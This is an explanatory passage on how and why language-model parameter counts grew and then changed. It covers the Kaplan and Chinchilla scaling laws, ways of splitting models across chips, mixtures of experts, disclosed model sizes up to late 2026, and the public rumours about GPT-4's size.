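In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their scaling laws for language models. They measured performance by the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. For models with ample text and training time, they found:

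loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and these reductions compound over several orders of magnitude. Going from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion lowers the predicted loss from 2.3 to 1.6, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token doubles from about 10% to about 20%.

A second formula says how large a model should be for a given compute budget:

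best size ≈ 1.3 billion × compute^0.73

Compute is measured here in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times as large but trains on only 1.9 times as much text.

To find this exponent, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, each on about half a million tokens. The researchers tracked the loss and the compute used during each run. Because large batches waste some computation, they adjusted the compute figures to what each run would have needed with small batches. At any given level of compute, small models had seen more text than large ones, and a model of intermediate size had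 the lowest loss. They plotted this best size against compute on logarithmic axes and got a nearly straight line with a slope of 0.73. As a check, they also derived the exponent from a formula fitted to the learning curves, which gave 0.71.

The best model for a given amount of compute is large because larger models learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues recommended stopping training early, when a model's loss was still about 10% above the minimum it would eventually reach. They estimated that researchers usually trained until the loss was within about 2% of that minimum. Training a model 2.7 times the size and stopping earlier would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

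OpenAI used these results when it planned GPT-3. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and used scaling laws to guide decisions about size and data. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 shows the change in practice. It took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model with 355 million parameters, because it trained on 300 billion tokens while RoBERTa-Large trained on 2 trillion.

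GPT-3 was smaller than the formula's best size. For the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute used to train it, the formula gives roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size. However, Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute.

The recommendation extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain why the formulas held, and they knew that the formulas would eventually contradict each other, because the recommended amount of text grows too slowly to prevent overfitting in very large models. They put the breaking point at around 10¹² parameters and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later GPT-3 had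 reached a third of that compute and a sixth of that size. Its loss still fell almost exactly as predicted, which supported the case for larger models but didn't prove that size was the best use of the compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later concluded that developers should have used smaller models and more text.

The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 can't explain the growth before then. T5, released three months before the law was published, was 94 times the size of GPT-1. That increase makes up two of the 3.2 orders of magnitude between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

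### Splitting a model across chips

A model takes up much more memory during training than afterwards. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, broke the requirement down for the usual training method, which does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and updates the parameters with an algorithm called Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (the directions in which it should change) and one of their squares. For each parameter, the chip must store:

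| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters therefore need 24 gigabytes, although the parameters alone fit in 3. The intermediate results of the calculation can take another 60 gigabytes, or about 8 if the program discards most of them and recalculates them when needed. With standard software, a chip with 32 gigabytes, such as Nvidia's V100, ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has.

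At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters need 2.8 terabytes of memory. That would fill 88 chips with 32 gigabytes each, before storing any intermediate results.

In data parallelism, the oldest way to share training among chips, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text, and the chips then average their gradients. This makes training faster, but the model still has to fit in one chip's memory. Between 2018 and 2021, engineers developed practical ways to divide the model itself among chips.

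Tensor splitting divides the matrices inside each layer. Shoeybi and colleagues gave each of eight GPUs an eighth of the columns of a feed-forward part's first matrix and the matching rows of its second. Each GPU can then work through its share of both matrices before the GPUs add up their results. They divided the attention part in a similar way. Together, the two parts require two exchanges of data per layer when the model makes its predictions and two more when the program works backwards through the layers. They trained their 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, with 64 copies of the model on eight GPUs each, and kept 76% of the efficiency of a single GPU.

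These exchanges are so frequent that the chips need very fast connections, which then existed only within a single server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues tried a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their maximum speed.

Pipeline splitting needs less communication. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. To keep them all busy, the program cuts each batch of text into smaller pieces and sends them through one after another, like cars on an assembly line. *GPipe*, an early system of this kind, achieved almost linear speedup (*GPipe*, 2018) as the number of chips grew. Some time is still lost while the pipeline fills and empties:

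idle time / useful time = (stages − 1) / pieces

With eight pipeline stages, the idle time is 88% of the useful time when the batch is split into eight pieces, and 11% when it is split into 64. Long pipelines therefore need large batches.

Optimizer-state splitting, the method in *ZeRO*, removes the duplication from data parallelism. Each chip keeps only its own share of Adam's averages and the precise copy of the parameters, which together take 12 bytes per parameter. The gradients, and then the parameters themselves, can be split in the same way. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, memory per chip falls from 120 gigabytes to 31 after the first step, 17 after the second and 1.9 after the third. The first two steps need no extra communication, and the third adds 50%. Microsoft used the method to train Turing-NLG.

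OpenAI split GPT-3 within and between layers. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, then worked out how best to combine the methods. They split tensors inside each server, split the pipeline between servers, and added data parallelism on top. They ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 Nvidia A100 chips at 52% of the chips' maximum speed. They were testing the speed of the training program and did not fully train the model, but they estimated that full training would take about three months at that rate.

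Record model sizes rose closely in step with these methods. GPT-2 was near the limit of what one chip could hold. Developers then split the layers of Megatron-LM and T5 across chips, divided Turing-NLG's optimizer data among chips, and spread GPT-3 over many servers. Compute soon replaced memory as the main limit. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 chips, at 16 gigabytes each, but that training it might take more than a year.

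### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models can add parameters without adding much compute. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) built one to translate 100 languages into English. They replaced every second feed-forward layer with a set of experts, and a router sent each token to at most two of them. Increasing the parameter count 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, raised training compute only 3.6-fold, from 6 to 22 core-years on Google's TPU chips. The largest model trained in four days on 2,048 cores. Their best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well.

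Routing was the difficult part because, without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Lepikhin and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use and capped the number of tokens per expert. Tokens over the cap skipped the experts and went to the next layer.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. They cited Kaplan and colleagues' results as a reason to pursue size, and asked whether more parameters would help even with the computation per token held fixed. Their largest model, Switch-C, has 2,048 experts in each layer and 1,571 billion parameters, which other works round to 1.5 or 1.6 trillion. They compared it with the largest T5 and with Switch-XXL, a smaller mixture of experts that does as much computation as T5:

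| Model | Parameters | Operations per text sequence | Loss after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |

Switch-C beats T5 with a seventh of the computation, so the parameters it leaves unused on each token still help. But it has 143 times as many parameters as T5, and Switch-XXL beats Switch-C with a quarter of the parameters and seven times the computation. A parameter in a mixture of experts clearly adds less than one in a dense model.

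The advantage was also smaller on practical tasks. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6, although their losses were similar. A partly trained Switch-XXL scored below T5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but above it on three tests of factual knowledge. Extra experts may mainly help a model store facts, which would explain this pattern, but Fedus and colleagues called the relationship poorly understood. Switch-XXL was also sometimes unstable in training. Such problems help explain why most record-setting language models of 2021 and 2022 were still dense.

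### Larger budgets

Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 on a single V100 GPU would take 288 years. Developers could shorten this only by buying or renting more chips. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Megatron-LM was trained on 512 GPUs in 2019, and PaLM on 6,144 of Google's newer TPUs in 2022.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that 10²³ FLOP cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 cloud prices. GPT-1 and GPT-2 used less compute than that, and GPT-3 used three times as much, on older chips that did less work per dollar. DeepMind's Go programs had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, so large technology companies could already afford such a run when GPT-1 came out, but they hadn't yet thought a language model worth the expense.

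Better chips contributed comparatively little. The Stanford researchers estimated that GPU speed and memory improved tenfold over four years. At that rate, chips would have become about 2.5 times as fast in the 19 months between BERT-Large and GPT-3. Training compute rose 589-fold in that time, according to Brown and colleagues' figures. The remaining factor of about 240 came from using more chips for longer, and from software that used more of their capacity.

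### How much of the growth each cause explains

Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens for a dense model, it is possible to separate the effect of larger budgets from the effect of spending them on size. Between BERT-Large and GPT-3, compute rose 589-fold, parameters 492-fold and training tokens only 1.2-fold. With the same increase in compute, other choices would have led to much smaller models:

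| How developers spend the extra compute | Growth in size from BERT-Large | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on size and text | 24-fold | 9 billion parameters |
| By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 | 105-fold | 37 billion parameters |
| Almost entirely on size, as they did | 492-fold | 175 billion parameters |

Dividing the extra compute equally between model size and training text would have increased parameter counts by 1.4 orders of magnitude, but they grew by 2.7. Larger budgets therefore explain about half the growth, and the preference for size over text explains the other half. The exponent of 0.73 accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.3 orders of magnitude in that second half. The rest was a one-time catch-up, because BERT-Large was very small for its compute. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters for that compute, compared with the actual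 355 million, though this is only a rough guide because BERT's training task differs from the one they studied.

The other causes don't fit into this sum because they set limits on growth more than they drove it. There would have been too little data to train on without unlabelled text, and models would have stayed near 1.4 billion parameters until chips had more memory if they couldn't be split across chips. Mixtures of experts added almost another order of magnitude, from GPT-3's 175 billion to Switch's 1.6 trillion, but only in total parameters.

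Erdil writes that from 2020 until March 2023 developers chose the size of their models to minimize training compute for a given level of ability. PaLM suggests that developers were already starting to put more of their added compute into training text during that period. Its training used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3's, with 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens. Growth in compute had also slowed, from a factor of 589 in 19 months to a factor of eight in 23 months. Even if Google had used all of PaLM's extra compute to add parameters, the model would have had about 1.4 trillion, and dense models would still have grown far more slowly than they did before GPT-3.

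## Why growth slowed after 2022 and how large models are in 2026

In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers could get better models from the same compute by making them smaller and training them on more text. This weakened the case for building dense models as large as PaLM, which Google presented the following month.

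### The Chinchilla experiment

Most of the largest dense models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The last column of the table shows how few tokens that was per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
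| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" began by training models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time. It then identified the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.

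Next they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. The larger the model, the less text it could train on within a budget. For each budget, plotting the final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve, with the best size at its lowest point. The best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.49.

Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

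loss ≈ E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the added loss from its limited training. Minimizing the total loss for a fixed amount of compute gave an exponent of 0.46.

Using the three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took about the same compute to train.

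Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. A panel of forecasters had expected the best model in June 2023, more than a year later, to score 63.4%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also narrowly beat Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA, by 77.4% to 76.6%, with less than a seventh of the parameters.

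Some of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher could have had other causes. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so more of the test material may have been in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where they thought this was less of a concern. They also trained Chinchilla with a newer version of the Adam algorithm, which improved results somewhat, and with a slightly different mix of text. Chinchilla and Gopher were their only comparable pair at that scale. But they had predicted the outcome from smaller runs, which makes it much more convincing than a single comparison would be.

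### Two rules for the same budget

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, each as compute to the power 0.5. People usually quote the result as 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, that ratio gives:

best size ≈ √(compute / 120)

For GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the best size is 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives 300 to 500 billion.

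The rules diverge further as budgets grow, because Kaplan and colleagues' exponent is 0.73:

| Increase in compute | Size, Kaplan | Text, Kaplan | Size, Chinchilla | Text, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 29-fold | 3.5-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |

If two developers start with models of the same size and increase compute a thousandfold, the one who follows Chinchilla's rule ends up with a model about a fifth as large as the one who follows Kaplan's. Chinchilla's rule also makes very large dense models hard to justify. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be the best choice only for a training run with about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 400 times GPT-3's compute, and 21 trillion tokens of text. They suspected that even this overestimated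 the best model size, which seemed to grow more slowly at the highest compute levels they studied.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the training text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured the loss partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. A model measured partway does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked less effective than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this biased the result towards larger models. They added that many of Kaplan's models were very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

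Later work supports the point about small models better than the one about the learning rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. In a model with around 10 million other parameters, embeddings make up half the total. That share shrinks as models grow, so the count without embeddings rises faster than the full count. A line fitted to small models using the count without embeddings is therefore too steep.

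To check this, Pearce and Song used the loss formula from the Chinchilla study to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes. Without counting embedding parameters, they got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters each, and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference, and in the opposite direction to what Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted.

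In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's law on two collections of web text and then made three corrections that brought it into agreement with Chinchilla's. They counted the computation in the last layer, which turns a token's numbers into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. They shortened the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. They also tuned the training algorithm separately for each scale. The first correction overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation, because Kaplan's count leaves out the last layer's matrix along with the embeddings. Porian and colleagues also found that careful lowering of the learning rate was not essential to Chinchilla's result.

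The Chinchilla study also has errors. Its third method gave an implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the study's confidence intervals. Pearce and Song report that the corrected constants give 0.51 instead of 0.46. This correction brings the third method closer to the other two, which strengthens the main result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also reports that the key findings hold under sizable changes to the inputs. An exponent near 0.5 is now much better supported than 0.73.

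### What the new rule cannot explain

Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's caused a one-time drop in model size and slowed later growth. At a fixed level of compute, going from GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter to 20 makes a model 3.4 times smaller. Later growth is slower because Chinchilla's rule has a lower exponent, so model size increases less for the same increase in compute. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year after mid-2020. At that pace, model size grows about 3.2-fold a year under Kaplan's rule and 2.2-fold under Chinchilla's.

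Models that followed Chinchilla's rule should therefore have kept growing. Fivefold annual growth in compute from PaLM's level in April 2022 would give a dense model with about 1.2 trillion parameters by December 2024. The leading models that month were much smaller. According to Erdil, the best open-weight models were then Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense models smaller than GPT-3, yet they outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. Erdil guessed from speeds and prices that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. He concluded that leading models had shrunk by nearly an order of magnitude since GPT-4.

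Something besides the new rule must have held sizes down.

### The cost of serving users

Erdil's main explanation is that demand for AI products surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, leaving developers with far more users to serve than they had planned for. Both scaling rules are meant to minimize loss for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for that purpose. A company that expects heavy use also has to pay for inference, and a smaller model costs less per token it produces.

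The loss formula shows how the trade works. With the corrected constants that Pearce and Song quote, it reads:

loss ≈ 1.817 + 482 / parameters^0.348 + 2,085 / tokens^0.366

Suppose a developer wants a smaller model with the same loss as Chinchilla. The formula gives the extra text needed to make up for the missing parameters. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which gives the last column.

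| Parameters | Tokens needed for the same loss | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Operations per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 70 billion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 35 billion |

Halving the model's size adds 30% to the training compute and halves the compute needed for every token served. The saving makes up for the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A second halving takes far longer to make up for its extra training, some 66 trillion tokens, or another model's lifetime of heavy use. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would let the model match the original's performance. These numbers are rough, because the formula comes from models trained at ratios much closer to 20 tokens per parameter, and because counting operations leaves out memory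 use. But they show why a popular product favours a model well below Chinchilla's best size, and why there is a limit to how small that model can be.

Engineers call this overtraining. Erdil's example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took much more training compute than Llama 2 70B but has the same number of parameters. This is the strongest evidence for any of his causes because Meta released both models.

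Developers can also shrink a model by distillation, training a small model to match a larger one. In the simplest version, the large model writes text and the small one trains on it. Other versions use the large model's internal states or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, but this was a guess. If he was right, the companies had larger models than the ones the public used, so the sizes of released models understate what developers were building.

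Reasoning models strengthened the case for small size. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, often generating many more tokens than the user sees. With ten reasoning tokens for each visible one, the half-size model in the example above saves enough compute to offset its extra training after about 230 billion visible tokens instead of 2.5 trillion. Speed also matters more, because a model that writes at reading pace is fast enough for ordinary chat but too slow if it has to generate ten hidden tokens for each visible one.

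The last cause Erdil gives is synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Producing a good example can take a lot of compute, for instance when a model attempts a problem many times and the developer keeps the best attempt. The developer can then use more compute while keeping the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because each token takes more compute to produce, as with the games that AlphaGo generated for its own training.

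Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed, and for closed models the figures needed to do so are secret. These causes also differ in how long they last. Erdil regarded the change of scaling rule as a one-time effect and expected demand for inference to grow more slowly after its first surge, so neither would keep making models smaller indefinitely.

### Disclosed sizes from 2023 to 2026

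Total parameter counts started to rise again, mostly because developers moved from dense models to mixtures of experts. The table lists prominent open-weight models.

| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 70 billion | 100% |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
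| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

Between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, the total parameter count rose by two thirds, while the number of parameters active on each token fell by more than 90%. Totals have roughly quadrupled since then. Active counts have grown too, but Kimi K3 still uses fewer parameters on each token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

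In its launch announcement for Kimi K3, Kimi says that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examines the released configuration, puts the number of active parameters at 104 billion. An article from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, puts it at 103 billion. The article also gives K3 96 layers in one passage and 93 in another, so 104 billion is probably the more reliable figure, though a difference of 1% hardly matters.

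The sources agree on the size of Qwen 3.8 Max. Qwen published the weights as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a name that gives both the total parameter count (2.4 trillion) and the active count (95 billion), and 华尔街见闻 repeats these figures. It was the first model in the Max line whose weights Alibaba released.

Moonshot AI also says that its models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters in total, is larger than Kimi K2 and smaller than K3. No larger open-weight model seems to have followed K3 by early December 2026. Mistral Large 4 has little more than a third of K3's parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a bid to return to the open-weight frontier. Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *Mistral releases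 open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral released the weights at the end of October.

The clearest example of how developers now add parameters is a smaller model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. Its developers made it larger than its predecessor mainly by raising the number of experts from 192 to 256, without changing the active count.

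#### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is unusual among developers of closed models because Musk regularly states their sizes. His figures have no independent check, and he gives only totals.

In July 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters and that its successor, Grok 4.6, would have 2 trillion, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Grok 4.6 came out in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In a September post, covered by Phoenix's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), he put Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion. Grok 4.8 was still in beta testing in early December.

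Grok 5 may be much larger. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Musk announced it in November 2025 with 6 trillion parameters, and said in April 2026 that xAI was training two models, one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. By 7 December 2026, xAI had not released Grok 5 or published its final size or active parameter count.

The reported sizes of older Grok versions are hard to reconcile. Grok 5 was announced at 6 trillion parameters, described as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would give those two 3 trillion each. But in June 2026 Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that the new 1.5-trillion-parameter model was about three times as large as the one xAI then had in service, which would give that one about 500 billion. Both statements can be true only if xAI had replaced Grok 4 with a model about a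 sixth of its size. That is possible, given the pressure to cut serving costs, but one of the figures may be wrong. Until xAI publishes more, the 3 trillion figure is too uncertain to use for 2025 in a trend line.

OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed no parameter count for GPT-6 or Claude Mythos. Any figure in circulation for either model is a rumour.

### 2021 and 2026 compared

The change since 2021 depends heavily on which parameters count, and for totals it also depends on which 2021 model comes first.

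| Count | 2021 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, starting from Switch | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.8 times as large |
| Total, starting from M6-10T | 10 trillion | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 3.6 times smaller |
| Active | 530 billion (Megatron-Turing NLG) | 104 billion (Kimi K3) | 5 times smaller |

Switch is the natural starting point for measuring growth in total parameter counts because Google documented it in detail and compared it carefully with other models. From Switch in January 2021 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, total parameter counts grew by an average of 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every six or seven years. The fitted rate between 2018 and 2022 was 0.9 orders of magnitude a year.

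In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba both announced models with higher totals than Switch. The academy's Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion. M6-10T was mainly a demonstration that a model of that size could fit on a modest number of chips, so its size is weak evidence of how large the useful models of the time were. If it is counted, the largest disclosed total has fallen since 2021, and even the larger of the two models that Musk described in April would only equal it.

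The fall in active parameters is easier to establish. Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM used more than 500 billion parameters on every token, and Llama 3.1 used 405 billion in 2024. Kimi K3's 104 billion seems to be the highest active count that any developer has disclosed in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well run models with more, since they have larger budgets than Moonshot AI, which itself ranks K3 below the best closed models. The disclosed figures show only that developers no longer need 500 billion active parameters to build a strong model, since K3 would easily outperform Megatron-Turing NLG on any current task.

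Active parameter counts may also become a less reliable guide to computation. In early December 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and runs some of its layers several times for each token. 凤凰网 reports that it is said to match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per training token underestimates training compute for such a design, because one parameter can be used in several multiplications per token.

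## What is known about the size of GPT-4

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed the model's parameter count, number of layers and hidden dimension, but the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gives none of these. OpenAI also withheld details of the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it built the dataset. The report describes GPT-4 only as a transformer-style model that predicts the next token, and OpenAI has never confirmed that it is a mixture of experts.

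On the day GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) interviewed several of the researchers who built it. They described their methods in general terms but would not discuss the model's size, its exact training data, the number of chips used or its carbon footprint.

The GPT-4 technical report contains a graph of loss against training compute. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and the graph shows how accurate the prediction was. But the compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, which hides how much compute GPT-4 used.

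*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to estimate GPT-4's size from the graph anyway. It assumed that GPT-4 followed Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law and that its loss on computer code was comparable to a loss on ordinary language. This gave about 17 trillion parameters, which would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, or 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3. The researchers doubted this result and guessed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts instead.

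### The public figures

All the well-known figures for GPT-4's size come from people outside OpenAI.

| Date | Who gave it | Figure | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras | about 100 trillion | conversations with OpenAI |
| March 2023 | Semafor, a news site | 1 trillion | none for this figure |
| June 2023 | George Hotz, programmer and founder of Comma.ai | 8 parts of 220 billion | none |
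| July 2023 | Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong of SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 1.8 trillion in 16 experts | "many sources", unnamed |
| March 2024 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | 1.8 trillion | none |

#### 100 trillion

Feldman gave Wired his figure of "about 100 trillion" parameters a year and a half before GPT-4 came out, and added that the model would not be ready for several years. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, an essay by the blogger who did most to spread the claim, describes how these qualifications disappeared. The blogger's September 2021 article presented the estimate as a definite number and changed "several years" to "a few years". Other people then made charts with a small dot for GPT-3 and an enormous circle for GPT-4. Two posts of these charts had five million views between them.

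Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure at an online meetup soon after the September article, but asked the audience not to publish what he said. The blogger waited until April 2022 to publish a correction, which did little to stop the charts from spreading. In January 2023 Altman called the figure "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the chart.

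Feldman may have reported a real conversation about a distant plan. GPT-4 did not exist yet, so nobody could have told him its final size. Altman's denial rules out 100 trillion parameters, but it is not evidence for or against the lower figures that followed.

#### One trillion

Ten days after GPT-4's launch, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) stated in a single sentence that the model had one trillion parameters. The article draws on eight people who knew the history of Musk's break with OpenAI, but it doesn't attribute the parameter count to any of them. OpenAI declined to comment on the article. One of the eight could well have known the size, but the figure could also be 1.8 trillion loosely rounded, or a rumour the reporter picked up elsewhere.

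#### Eight times 220 billion

Hotz gave his figure in Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a podcast interview mainly about his new computer company. He said he knew "some rough numbers on the weights". When a host suggested a trillion parameters, he replied that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, or 1.76 trillion in all. He had never worked at OpenAI and did not say where he had heard this. The hosts warned in their notes that the discussion of GPT-4 was mostly rumour.

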